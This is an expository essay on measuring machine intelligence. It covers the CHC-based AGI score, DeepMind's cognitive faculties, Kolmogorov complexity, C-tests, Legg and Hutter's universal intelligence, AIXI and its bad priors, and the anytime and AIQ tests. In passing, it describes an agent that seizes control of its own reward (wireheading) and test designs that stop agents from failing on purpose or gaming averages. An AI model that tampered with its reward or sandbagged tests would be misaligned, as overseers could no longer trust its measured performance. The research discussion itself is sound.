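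Giving these tasks to machines raises the invariance problem again. A person who hears a list of digits and repeats it backwards has to remember the digits, so the task measures working memory. A language model that receives the list as text still has every digit in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but it is not clear that they used the ability that the task measures in people.

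### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It has ten "faculties" and draws on experimental psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is a domain in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but DeepMind proposes measuring it separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware.

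In this procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they plot the system's position in the human distribution for each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles with no total. Hendrycks and colleagues' score isn't based on such a sample, so it can't show what share of adults would reach 100%.

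Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. Few people would meet that standard. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, near the top of the usual range for human tests, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being above the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, the chance would be 1 in 1,024. A system could therefore fall short of the standard and still have a more even profile than most adults.

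Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that the same model would then count as more intelligent with a better harness, and that internet access would turn a test of historical memory into a test of searching. They say the people in the comparison sample should at least have the same tools.

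The paper profiles three invented systems and no real ones. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling real systems, with the largest gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes a benchmark built for the executive functions track.

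The quality of the winning entries is disputed. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade site nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports online complaints that a different winning entry was plainly AI-generated. New benchmarks are only the first stage of the procedure, and a profile also needs the human sample.

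### Weights and totals

The CHC model does not imply that its abilities should count equally. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same model but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with no body and perfect scores on everything else would get 50% on that measure and 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

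How the domains are divided also affects their weights. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, as more recent versions of the CHC model do. If the two were merged and scored at their average, and all nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory not designed with AI in mind, but objects that adapting the tests, setting the weights and combining the scores are all left to discretion.

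Reynolds distinguishes two assumptions behind any such total. The first is that a point means the same amount of improvement in every domain, which scoring every domain from 0 to 10 does not establish. The second is that a gain in one domain can make up for a failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to reject the second assumption themselves. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each domain along with the total.

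One could also use an average that penalises unevenness, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the domain scores as fractions of their maximum, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and a smaller $p$ gives low scores more influence. GPT-5 has an $M_1$ of 57% and an $M_{0.5}$ of 49%, compared with 27% and 15% for GPT-4. The proposed measure combines the results over a range of $p$, and GPT-5 scores about 24% on it.

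The penalty has its own drawback. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any domain score is zero. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0%. If a grader gave it one point out of ten for that domain, its geometric mean would rise to 49%, while its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. A measure that depends so heavily on the weakest domain requires very accurate scores there, which hand grading is unlikely to provide.

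### People as the model

Both lists describe human abilities, and a machine could be highly capable in ways that neither covers. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They expect later versions of their list to need abilities that people don't have, and think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues' examples are narrower still, since they are all in English and assume a particular culture.

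Hendrycks and colleagues defend using human intelligence as the model by arguing that people are "the only existing example of general intelligence". A list of abilities drawn up from scratch would be guesswork, whereas the CHC model rests on over a century of factor analysis, and almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests now follow it. Burnell and colleagues argue similarly that a system with a marked weakness in any of their ten faculties would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

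This is a good argument for using people to decide what a human-level system must be able to do. If most adults can learn a colleague's name and remember it the next day, a system that can't lacks part of human generality, however good it is at calculus. But the argument doesn't establish that a human test item measures the same ability in a machine, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo denied. It also doesn't make the human list suitable for measuring intelligence in general, as opposed to similarity to people.

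Factor analysis also detects only abilities in which people differ. A list based on it would therefore omit any ability that all healthy adults have equally, even though a machine might lack it. DeepMind's list is less exposed to this problem because it draws on experiments and studies of brain-damaged patients, which can reveal an ability even if it hardly varies among healthy people.

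## Intelligence defined through program length

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to derive the difficulty of test items from a theory that measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Researchers have used this theory to generate items and to define intelligence as average success over every task a computer could pose.

### The shortest program

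A typical IQ item gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that 10 isn't the only answer that fits. The $k$th number could be $2k$, but it could also be

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48,$$

which gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. The longer formula is just $2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$, and the added part is zero for the first four numbers. With a different multiplier in front of the brackets, the fifth number can be anything at all. So the four numbers don't settle the answer. We choose 10 because $2k$ is the simpler rule, a preference called Occam's razor, and a test that marks 10 as correct rewards people for sharing it.

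Kolmogorov complexity makes "simpler" exact. For a string of symbols $x$, it is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$ on a *reference machine* $U$:

$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

The reference machine must be universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, as most programming languages can. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n - 10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

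The same string can have a short program on one machine and a longer one on another. But any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first gets an interpreter for them. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, no string can be more than 500 bits more complex on the first machine than on the second. For any two machines $U$ and $V$ there is therefore a constant $c$, the same for every string, such that

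$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c(U, V).$$

Under this *invariance theorem*, the choice of machine is almost irrelevant for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it can matter a lot for one of ten bits, since the constant can be much larger than ten.

No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, another program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That second program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print. Finding a program that prints $x$ gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, but a shorter program that is still running might also print $x$.

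The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that avoids this problem by charging for running time as well as length:

$$Kt_U(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t(p) \,\},$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. A 20-bit program that runs for $2^{30}$ steps (about a billion) has a total of 50. A 40-bit program that finishes in 32 steps has a total of 45, so $Kt$ favours the longer program. A search for the best program can now abandon a candidate as soon as its total exceeds the best one found so far, which makes $Kt$ computable, though often very slowly.

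### Compression as a test

In 1997 and 1998 David Dowe and Alan Hajek proposed adding compression to the Turing test. The philosopher Ned Block had argued that a machine could pass the test with a table of ready-made replies. If the judge sends ten messages and has a thousand to choose from each time, the table must cover $10^{30}$ conversations. Nobody could build it, but it is logically possible, and most people wouldn't call it intelligent. Dowe and Hajek wanted to require that the machine also have a compressed representation of the subject under discussion. A table of replies isn't compressed, so it wouldn't qualify. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the proposal was to test for compression with problems of *inductive inference*, which require finding the pattern behind some data. Dowe and Hajek also aimed to answer John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a person who knows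 no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

Legg and Hutter think no such addition is necessary. They count a system as intelligent if it can solve a huge range of problems, even by using an enormous table. The disagreement is about whether intelligence depends only on what a system achieves or also on how it achieves it. On the second view, testers need to know something about how the machine works inside, which is consistent with Dowe and Hajek calling their test non-behavioural.

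Matthew Mahoney suggested replacing the conversation with a text compression test. A program that gives probability $p$ to the letter that comes next can store that letter in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make short files. Training a language model to predict the next word has much the same goal. In 2007 Legg and Hutter put the best compressors at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1. They also mention as a weakness of the test that a young child knows a good deal about how to act in the world, but this knowledge is little help in compressing an encyclopaedia.

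### The C-test

The C-test, with C for "comprehension", dates from 1998. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but a computer generates the series and calculates the $Kt$ of each one, which serves as its difficulty. Here are three of them:

| Difficulty | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

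The second item interleaves two series. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y, x, which go backwards through the alphabet one letter at a time and wrap round from a to z. The letters in between are a, c, e, which go forwards two at a time. The eighth letter belongs to the second series, so it is g.

Each series must have one pattern that explains every letter without exceptions and is clearly simpler than any rival. This keeps the right answer from being a matter of taste and makes it depend less on the reference machine. If the best pattern takes 12 bits and the next best takes 30, a change of machine has to shift their relative lengths by more than 18 bits to alter the answer. But a shift of only a few bits can change which of two items counts as harder.

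Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives the score of a test taker $\pi$ as

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h}).$$

There are $N$ series at each difficulty $h$, and Hit is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exponent $e$ sets how much extra weight harder items get. Suppose one person solves 90% of the items at difficulty 8 and 20% at difficulty 12, and another solves 60% and 45%. With $e = 0$ the first scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05, but with $e = 1$ the second does, 10.2 to 9.6. The ranking therefore depends on $e$, which someone has to choose because the theory sets the difficulties but not their weights.

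In a preliminary trial, people did worse on series with higher calculated difficulty. Their scores also correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test, according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. This is good evidence that program length captures part of what makes a series hard for people, since the designers computed that length without using anyone's answers.

The C-test provides weaker evidence about machines. Its designers had planned to give it to machines too, until the 960-line program got respectable scores on IQ tests with methods for a few familiar item types. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this to confirm that C-tests measure at most part of intelligence. Researchers disagree about how large that part is. Critics point out that some people everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular abilities. Defenders answer that finding a pattern already takes memory, to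 store and match observations, and deduction, to check a hypothesis against them.

The idea is still in use. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests current AI models on compression and prediction with problems of increasing complexity, and avoids questions that depend on human knowledge.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's main objection to the C-test is that the test taker only watches and predicts. They wanted to test agents that act, so they started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

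Legg and Hutter formalize "achieving goals" as earning reward in the loop of actions, observations and rewards described earlier. An agent's success in an environment $\mu$ is its expected total reward $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$. Comparisons of total reward can depend heavily on when one stops counting. An agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle has 90 after 100 cycles, while one that earns 0.2 during 80 cycles of exploration and 1.0 from then on has only 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by admitting only environments in which the total can never exceed 1. For example, an environment might give a reward of a half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second and so on. The environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

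For the "wide range", they take all environments that a computer program could generate. Chance events are allowed if a program can compute their probabilities. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter again use Occam's razor and halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. The result is *universal intelligence*:

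$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The weights add up to no more than 1 because $K$ here uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. A score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly. An agent that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation does better in almost every environment with any structure. The table is useless in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, but an agent that also remembers its recent actions can learn to alternate.

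Planning helps in another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a playground slide. In cycle $k$, resting at the bottom gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives $2^{-k}$. An agent that looks one step ahead rests forever. One that looks two steps ahead climbs and then slides, which gives more than five times as much reward over the two cycles as resting.

Because the weights shrink so fast, specialists do very badly. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere, rather like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A generalist earns half the reward everywhere. Their scores are

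$$\Upsilon(\text{specialist}) = 2^{-10} \approx 0.001, \qquad \Upsilon(\text{generalist}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2^{-2} + 2^{-5} + 2^{-10}\right) \approx 0.14.$$

But complexity depends on the reference machine. On another machine the specialist's environment might take only 1 bit, and the other two 6 and 7:

| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Weight | Bits on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
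| First | 2 | 0.250 | 6 | 0.016 |
| Second | 5 | 0.031 | 7 | 0.008 |
| Third (the specialist's) | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.500 |
| **Specialist's score** | | **0.001** | | **0.50** |
| **Generalist's score** | | **0.14** | | **0.26** |

The specialist now scores higher, although neither agent has changed. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. No complexity shifted by more than 9 bits, which would be negligible for a long string, but a 9-bit shift multiplies or divides a weight by 512.

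### Simple environments and hard ones

Even with the reference machine fixed, a few simple environments dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with complexities up to 4 bits carry about 95% of the weight. Many of the simplest, such as one that always gives the same observation and reward, don't distinguish between agents. An agent that excelled at complex tasks but did badly at trivial ones would get a poor score.

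A complex environment is not necessarily a hard one. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In a subtler case from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a complicated part of the environment opens up only after one particular sequence of $n$ actions. With two possible actions at each step, a random agent has a 1 in $2^n$ chance of ever seeing that part. Legg and Hutter know that complexity and difficulty differ, but they deliberately weight environments by complexity. They want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses, and those hypotheses describe the environment rather than the best way to behave in it.

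Hernández-Orallo argues that this was a wrong turn after the C-test. In a letter series, the pattern is both the task and the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive environment they come apart, and the solution is what determines difficulty. The proposed difficulty of a task is therefore the length of the shortest agent that does acceptably well on it:

$$h(\mu) = \min\{\, L(\pi) : \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)] \ge 1 - \epsilon \,\}.$$

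$L(\pi)$ is the length of the agent's program, $R$ is its result on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is the shortfall that still counts as acceptable. Testers would average an agent's results at each level of difficulty and then add up the averages. An agent with an 80-bit program can't do acceptably on any task with a difficulty above 80, because a task's difficulty is the length of the shortest program that does acceptably on it. If only acceptable results count, the total therefore stays finite without weights that shrink towards zero, and hard tasks can matter as much as easy ones. But the difficulties still depend on the reference machine, and finding the shortest acceptable agent may be extremely hard.

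### AIXI and the choice of machine

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It begins by giving every computable environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. As it acts, it adjusts these weights according to how well each environment predicted what has happened. It then calculates the expected future reward of each possible course of action, averaged over the weighted environments, and takes the first step of the course with the highest expected reward.

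Suppose only two environments still fit AIXI's experience, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and both assigned probability 1 to that experience. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The left button gives a reward of 0.6 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while the right button gives 0.2 in the first and 1 in the second. The expected reward is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ for the left button and $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$ for the right, so AIXI presses the left one. This is the best choice given AIXI's experience, even though it earns nothing if the second environment is the real one.

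No agent can score higher than AIXI on $\Upsilon$, because $\Upsilon$ is what AIXI maximises. AIXI's score is an upper bound, but AIXI can't be built because $K$ is incomputable. Researchers have built computable approximations of it, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later designed practical tests based on similar ideas.

AIXI's optimality also assumes that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly AIXI can perform when the machines differ. Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, where a prior is the set of weights an agent gives to environments before it has any experience. For any computable policy, however foolish, they choose a machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy,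 but never gives any reward after the first deviation.

Suppose AIXI gives this threatening environment a probability of 99%, and the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. Following the policy earns an average reward of about 0.33. Deviating has a 99% chance of earning nothing and a 1% chance of earning at most 1, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy and does worse than guessing by coin toss. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because an agent that follows the policy gets the same observations in the threatening environment as in the real one.

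A poor choice of machine does much less harm to a pure predictor than to an agent, which sees only the consequences of its own actions. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so the poor choice adds only a limited number of errors.

The choice of machine also affects the measure itself. A machine can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which pressing one button first brings full reward forever and pressing the other first brings none. On that machine, an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first move, whatever else it can do. An AIXI built for a different machine could easily press the wrong button. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. They conclude that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence.

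A weaker claim is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This doesn't depend on the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, there is an environment that rewards the agent's choice at the point where they first differ and punishes the rival's.

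Other bad priors cause different failures. Under the *indifference prior*, an agent with a limited lifetime cannot affect its expected reward, so all policies are equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between two simple machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and the later proofs do not rule this out. It is hard, however, to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

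One could also require short translations between the chosen machine and some standard machine. With the figures above, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The reverse translation needs little more than a description of the policy, so this rule wouldn't exclude a dogmatic machine with a simple policy. The rule also doesn't specify how to choose the standard machine.

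Making the agent explore more would help it escape from a bad prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores enough to approach the best possible average value in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But that standard compares the agent with the best it can still do from its current situation, so an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad. The exploration can also require actions that the agent expects to be disastrous. Changing the agent also doesn't change the intelligence measure, which still needs a reference machine to set its weights.

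### Whether any agent is general

Some critics argue that no agent can be generally intelligent, whichever machine one uses. They rely on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, according to which all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. A method that beats another on some problems must therefore do worse than it on others.

For example, suppose the task is to predict the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two. The rule "repeat the second bit" is right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111). Every other rule is also right for exactly four, so no rule is better than any other if all eight sequences are equally likely.

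Hernández-Orallo replies that the theorems apply only under conditions that real problems don't meet. They require that shuffling the problems leaves their probabilities unchanged, so that a problem and its opposite are equally likely. The problems we face come from physical laws and living creatures, which make regular patterns more common than random ones. Suppose that, among three-bit sequences, 000 and 111 have a probability of 0.3 each and the other six share the remaining 0.4 equally. Then predicting that the third bit repeats the second is right 73% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 27% of the time. Legg and Hutter give the same answer to Bruce Edmonds, who had raised the objection against universal intelligence. They say the theorems don't apply because their weights are not uniform.

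I think the reply succeeds against the claim that all agents are equally good.

However, it does not specify which problems should count as likely, and an agent is general only relative to some choice of likely problems. In universal intelligence, the reference machine determines that choice.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether even human intelligence is general. LeCun held that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about words. He argued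 that a person with unlimited pen and paper can carry out any computation, but is extremely inefficient at most of them.

Legg and Hutter's formula is compatible with both positions on how general people are. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than people, and say that only experiments could tell.

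The formula doesn't account for LeCun's point about inefficiency, because Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Fast learning does raise an agent's universal intelligence, since the agent loses reward while it is still working out what to do. The AI researcher François Chollet later used the same mathematics to build a definition of intelligence around efficient learning.

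### Goals as rewards

The formula also assumes that one can express any goal as a reward that the agent tries to maximise. An agent therefore gets credit for its abilities only if it uses them to pursue the reward.

Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. Minimising reward is just as hard as maximising it, since replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns one task into the other. The twin is therefore as capable as AIXI, yet it has the lowest score of all. An agent that ignored the reward and pursued its own goals could also score badly, however good it was at achieving them. The formula can reasonably be defended as a test, because any test depends on the test taker's cooperation, and someone who deliberately answers an IQ test wrongly also gets a low score. This defence is less convincing for a *definition* of intelligence, because the twin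 doesn't lack any ability.

The source of the reward is also unclear. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. People make this interpretation internally, as when a burn hurts. But an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, and that they include it in the environment to keep the formula simple.

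Finally, as with the chimpanzee and the buttons, total reward combines the ability to work out what the task is with the ability to do it. A person who could play a game perfectly after one sentence of instruction might spend many cycles discovering its aim from rewards alone, losing points in each.

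## Universal tests that can be run on people and machines

Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's rewards over infinitely many environments, which no test can do. In their 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a test needs more than the obvious shortcut of sampling some environments, stopping each one after a fixed number of cycles and using a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They design a test intended for any agent, fast or slow, including people, apes and programs.

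### Problems with a simple sample

If testers sampled environments by the formula's weights, an environment with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time. Banning repeats would hardly help, because testers would then draw the simplest environments almost in order, and many of those don't distinguish between agents.

Legg and Hutter's rule that the total reward can never exceed 1 also causes problems. An environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards satisfies the rule, but the agent's later actions don't matter. The rule also makes average rewards useless, because after 1,000 cycles no agent's average can be above 0.001, and it keeps falling towards zero for good and bad agents alike.

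The formula also leaves out time. A computable environment may take hours to respond to an action, and an agent may take years to choose one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that one could measure speed separately from intelligence. But they object that leaving time out entirely makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search would qualify as intelligent.

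### Choosing usable environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments to be *reward-sensitive* so that they discriminate between agents. Whatever an agent has done so far, it must have at least two ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within a set number of actions. An agent may still make an irreversible mistake, but its later actions must affect its reward. Draughts fails this requirement because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. Testers could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

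Environments must also be *balanced*: rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages 0. Suppose a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons. It gets 1 if its button matches the white ball's cell, −1 if it matches the black ball's, and 0 otherwise. Four arrangements are equally likely: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty. Always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average, and always pressing the second or the third earns −0.25. A random agent presses each button equally often and averages 0, so any score above 0 is better than chance.

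For complexity, they adapt Levin's $Kt$, which adds program length to the logarithm of running time. An environment has no natural end, so they use its slowest response in the first $n$ cycles:

$$Kt^{\max}(\mu, n) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t_{\max}(p, n) \,\},$$

where $p$ is any program that generates $\mu$, and $t_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps it takes to respond. The measure is computable, and because each extra unit halves an environment's chance of selection, slow environments seldom appear.

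If a test scores agents by their average reward, a fast agent could act at random until its average happened to be positive and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by counting fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If an environment lasts 60 seconds and the agent makes 20 actions in the first 30 seconds and none afterwards, only the first 10 count. If it makes all 20 in the first 3 seconds, only one counts.

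### The anytime test

Testers with limited time can use many environments briefly or a few for longer. A weak agent needs simple environments and a strong one needs complex ones, which take longer to work out, so the best choice depends on the agent. The *anytime test* therefore adapts as it goes, and testers can stop it whenever they like and still get a score. It differs from ordinary adaptive testing in that the difficulties come from theory instead of other test takers' answers. The procedure is:

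1. Set the complexity level $\xi$ to 1 and the time $\tau$ to something very short, such as a microsecond.
2. Pick an unused environment with a complexity between $\xi - 1$ and $\xi$. If none is left, raise $\xi$ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act for time $\tau$, and record its average reward $R$.
4. Change $\xi$ to $\xi(1 + R/2)$ and $\tau$ to $1.5\tau$.
5. Return to step 2 until time runs out. The score is the average of $R$ over all the environments used.

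Only the complexity depends on the agent's success. The time always grows by half, so that it eventually suits an agent of any speed. If testers already know that the agent is a person, they can start higher, say with a complexity of 4 and a time of 20 seconds. A run might then look like this:

| Environment | Complexity level | Seconds | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 20 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
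| 2 | 5.0 | 30 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 45 | −0.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 68 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 101 | 0.1 | 7.4 |

The score after five environments is 0.28. The level changes in proportion to the reward so that agents have less reason to fail on purpose to get easy environments again. A perfect result raises the level by half, and reversing that increase takes an average reward of −0.67. An agent that alternated between these two results would average about 0.17.

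The starting time strongly affects the scores of slow agents. If a 20-minute test started at one microsecond, a person would go through about 50 environments, and the first 35 would each last less than a second and count as zeros. With an average reward of 0.3 in the other 15, the person would score only 0.09. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to matter in short tests, and they note that its influence shrinks as the test gets longer. They also offer a version that counts actions instead of seconds.

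A more serious difficulty is that the score gives no extra weight to complex environments. An agent that settles at level 10, with small rewards on either side of zero, scores about the same as one that settles at level 100: roughly zero. An agent has to keep moving to higher levels to keep a positive score in a long test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected intelligent agents to manage this, because very complex environments contain simple patterns that such agents can exploit, but they had not yet confirmed it for their complexity measure.

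### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates programs from random bits and uses each one as an environment. A program's chance of coming up halves with every extra bit, so the sampling supplies the weights and the score is a plain average:

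$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ earns in one trial with program $p_i$. This avoids the search for shortest programs, which is very expensive. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. The drawback is that testers know only the length of one program for each environment and not the environment's complexity.

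The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, in which a program moves along a tape and changes the numbers on it. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discarded programs that never read the agent's actions, never wrote any output, or took more than 1,000 steps to respond. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, and they ran each program with both settings, so a random agent has an AIQ of zero.

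They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest in trials of 100,000 cycles:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for later rewards |
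| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Scores fell in shorter trials. MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, but the other agents stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations consistently raised its score.

Legg and Veness had expected this ranking and take it as a sign that the measure behaves sensibly. This is fairly weak evidence, since many collections of simple tasks would probably rank these agents the same way. They also got similar results with 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5. But they tried only one language, and they say that another could favour other environments. For example, a language built around lists would favour environments that lists describe compactly, and one with built-in physics might come closer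 to the real world.

Simple environments still carry a lot of weight in the AIQ. Programs of 10 symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the environments. To reduce noise, Legg and Veness spent only about 20% of their runs on these, but the calculation restores each group of programs to its original weight. Many environments generated by 30-symbol programs, by contrast, looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

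### People against Q-learning

Legg and Veness tested only programs, but the first trials of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's approach also included people. Each environment was a small network of cells, and the agent's actions took it from one cell to another. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved around the network, each repeating the same sequence of actions. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The agent had to work out which was which and stay close to Good.

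Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, began with programs. One of them used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s, a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it makes a small correction:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right].$$

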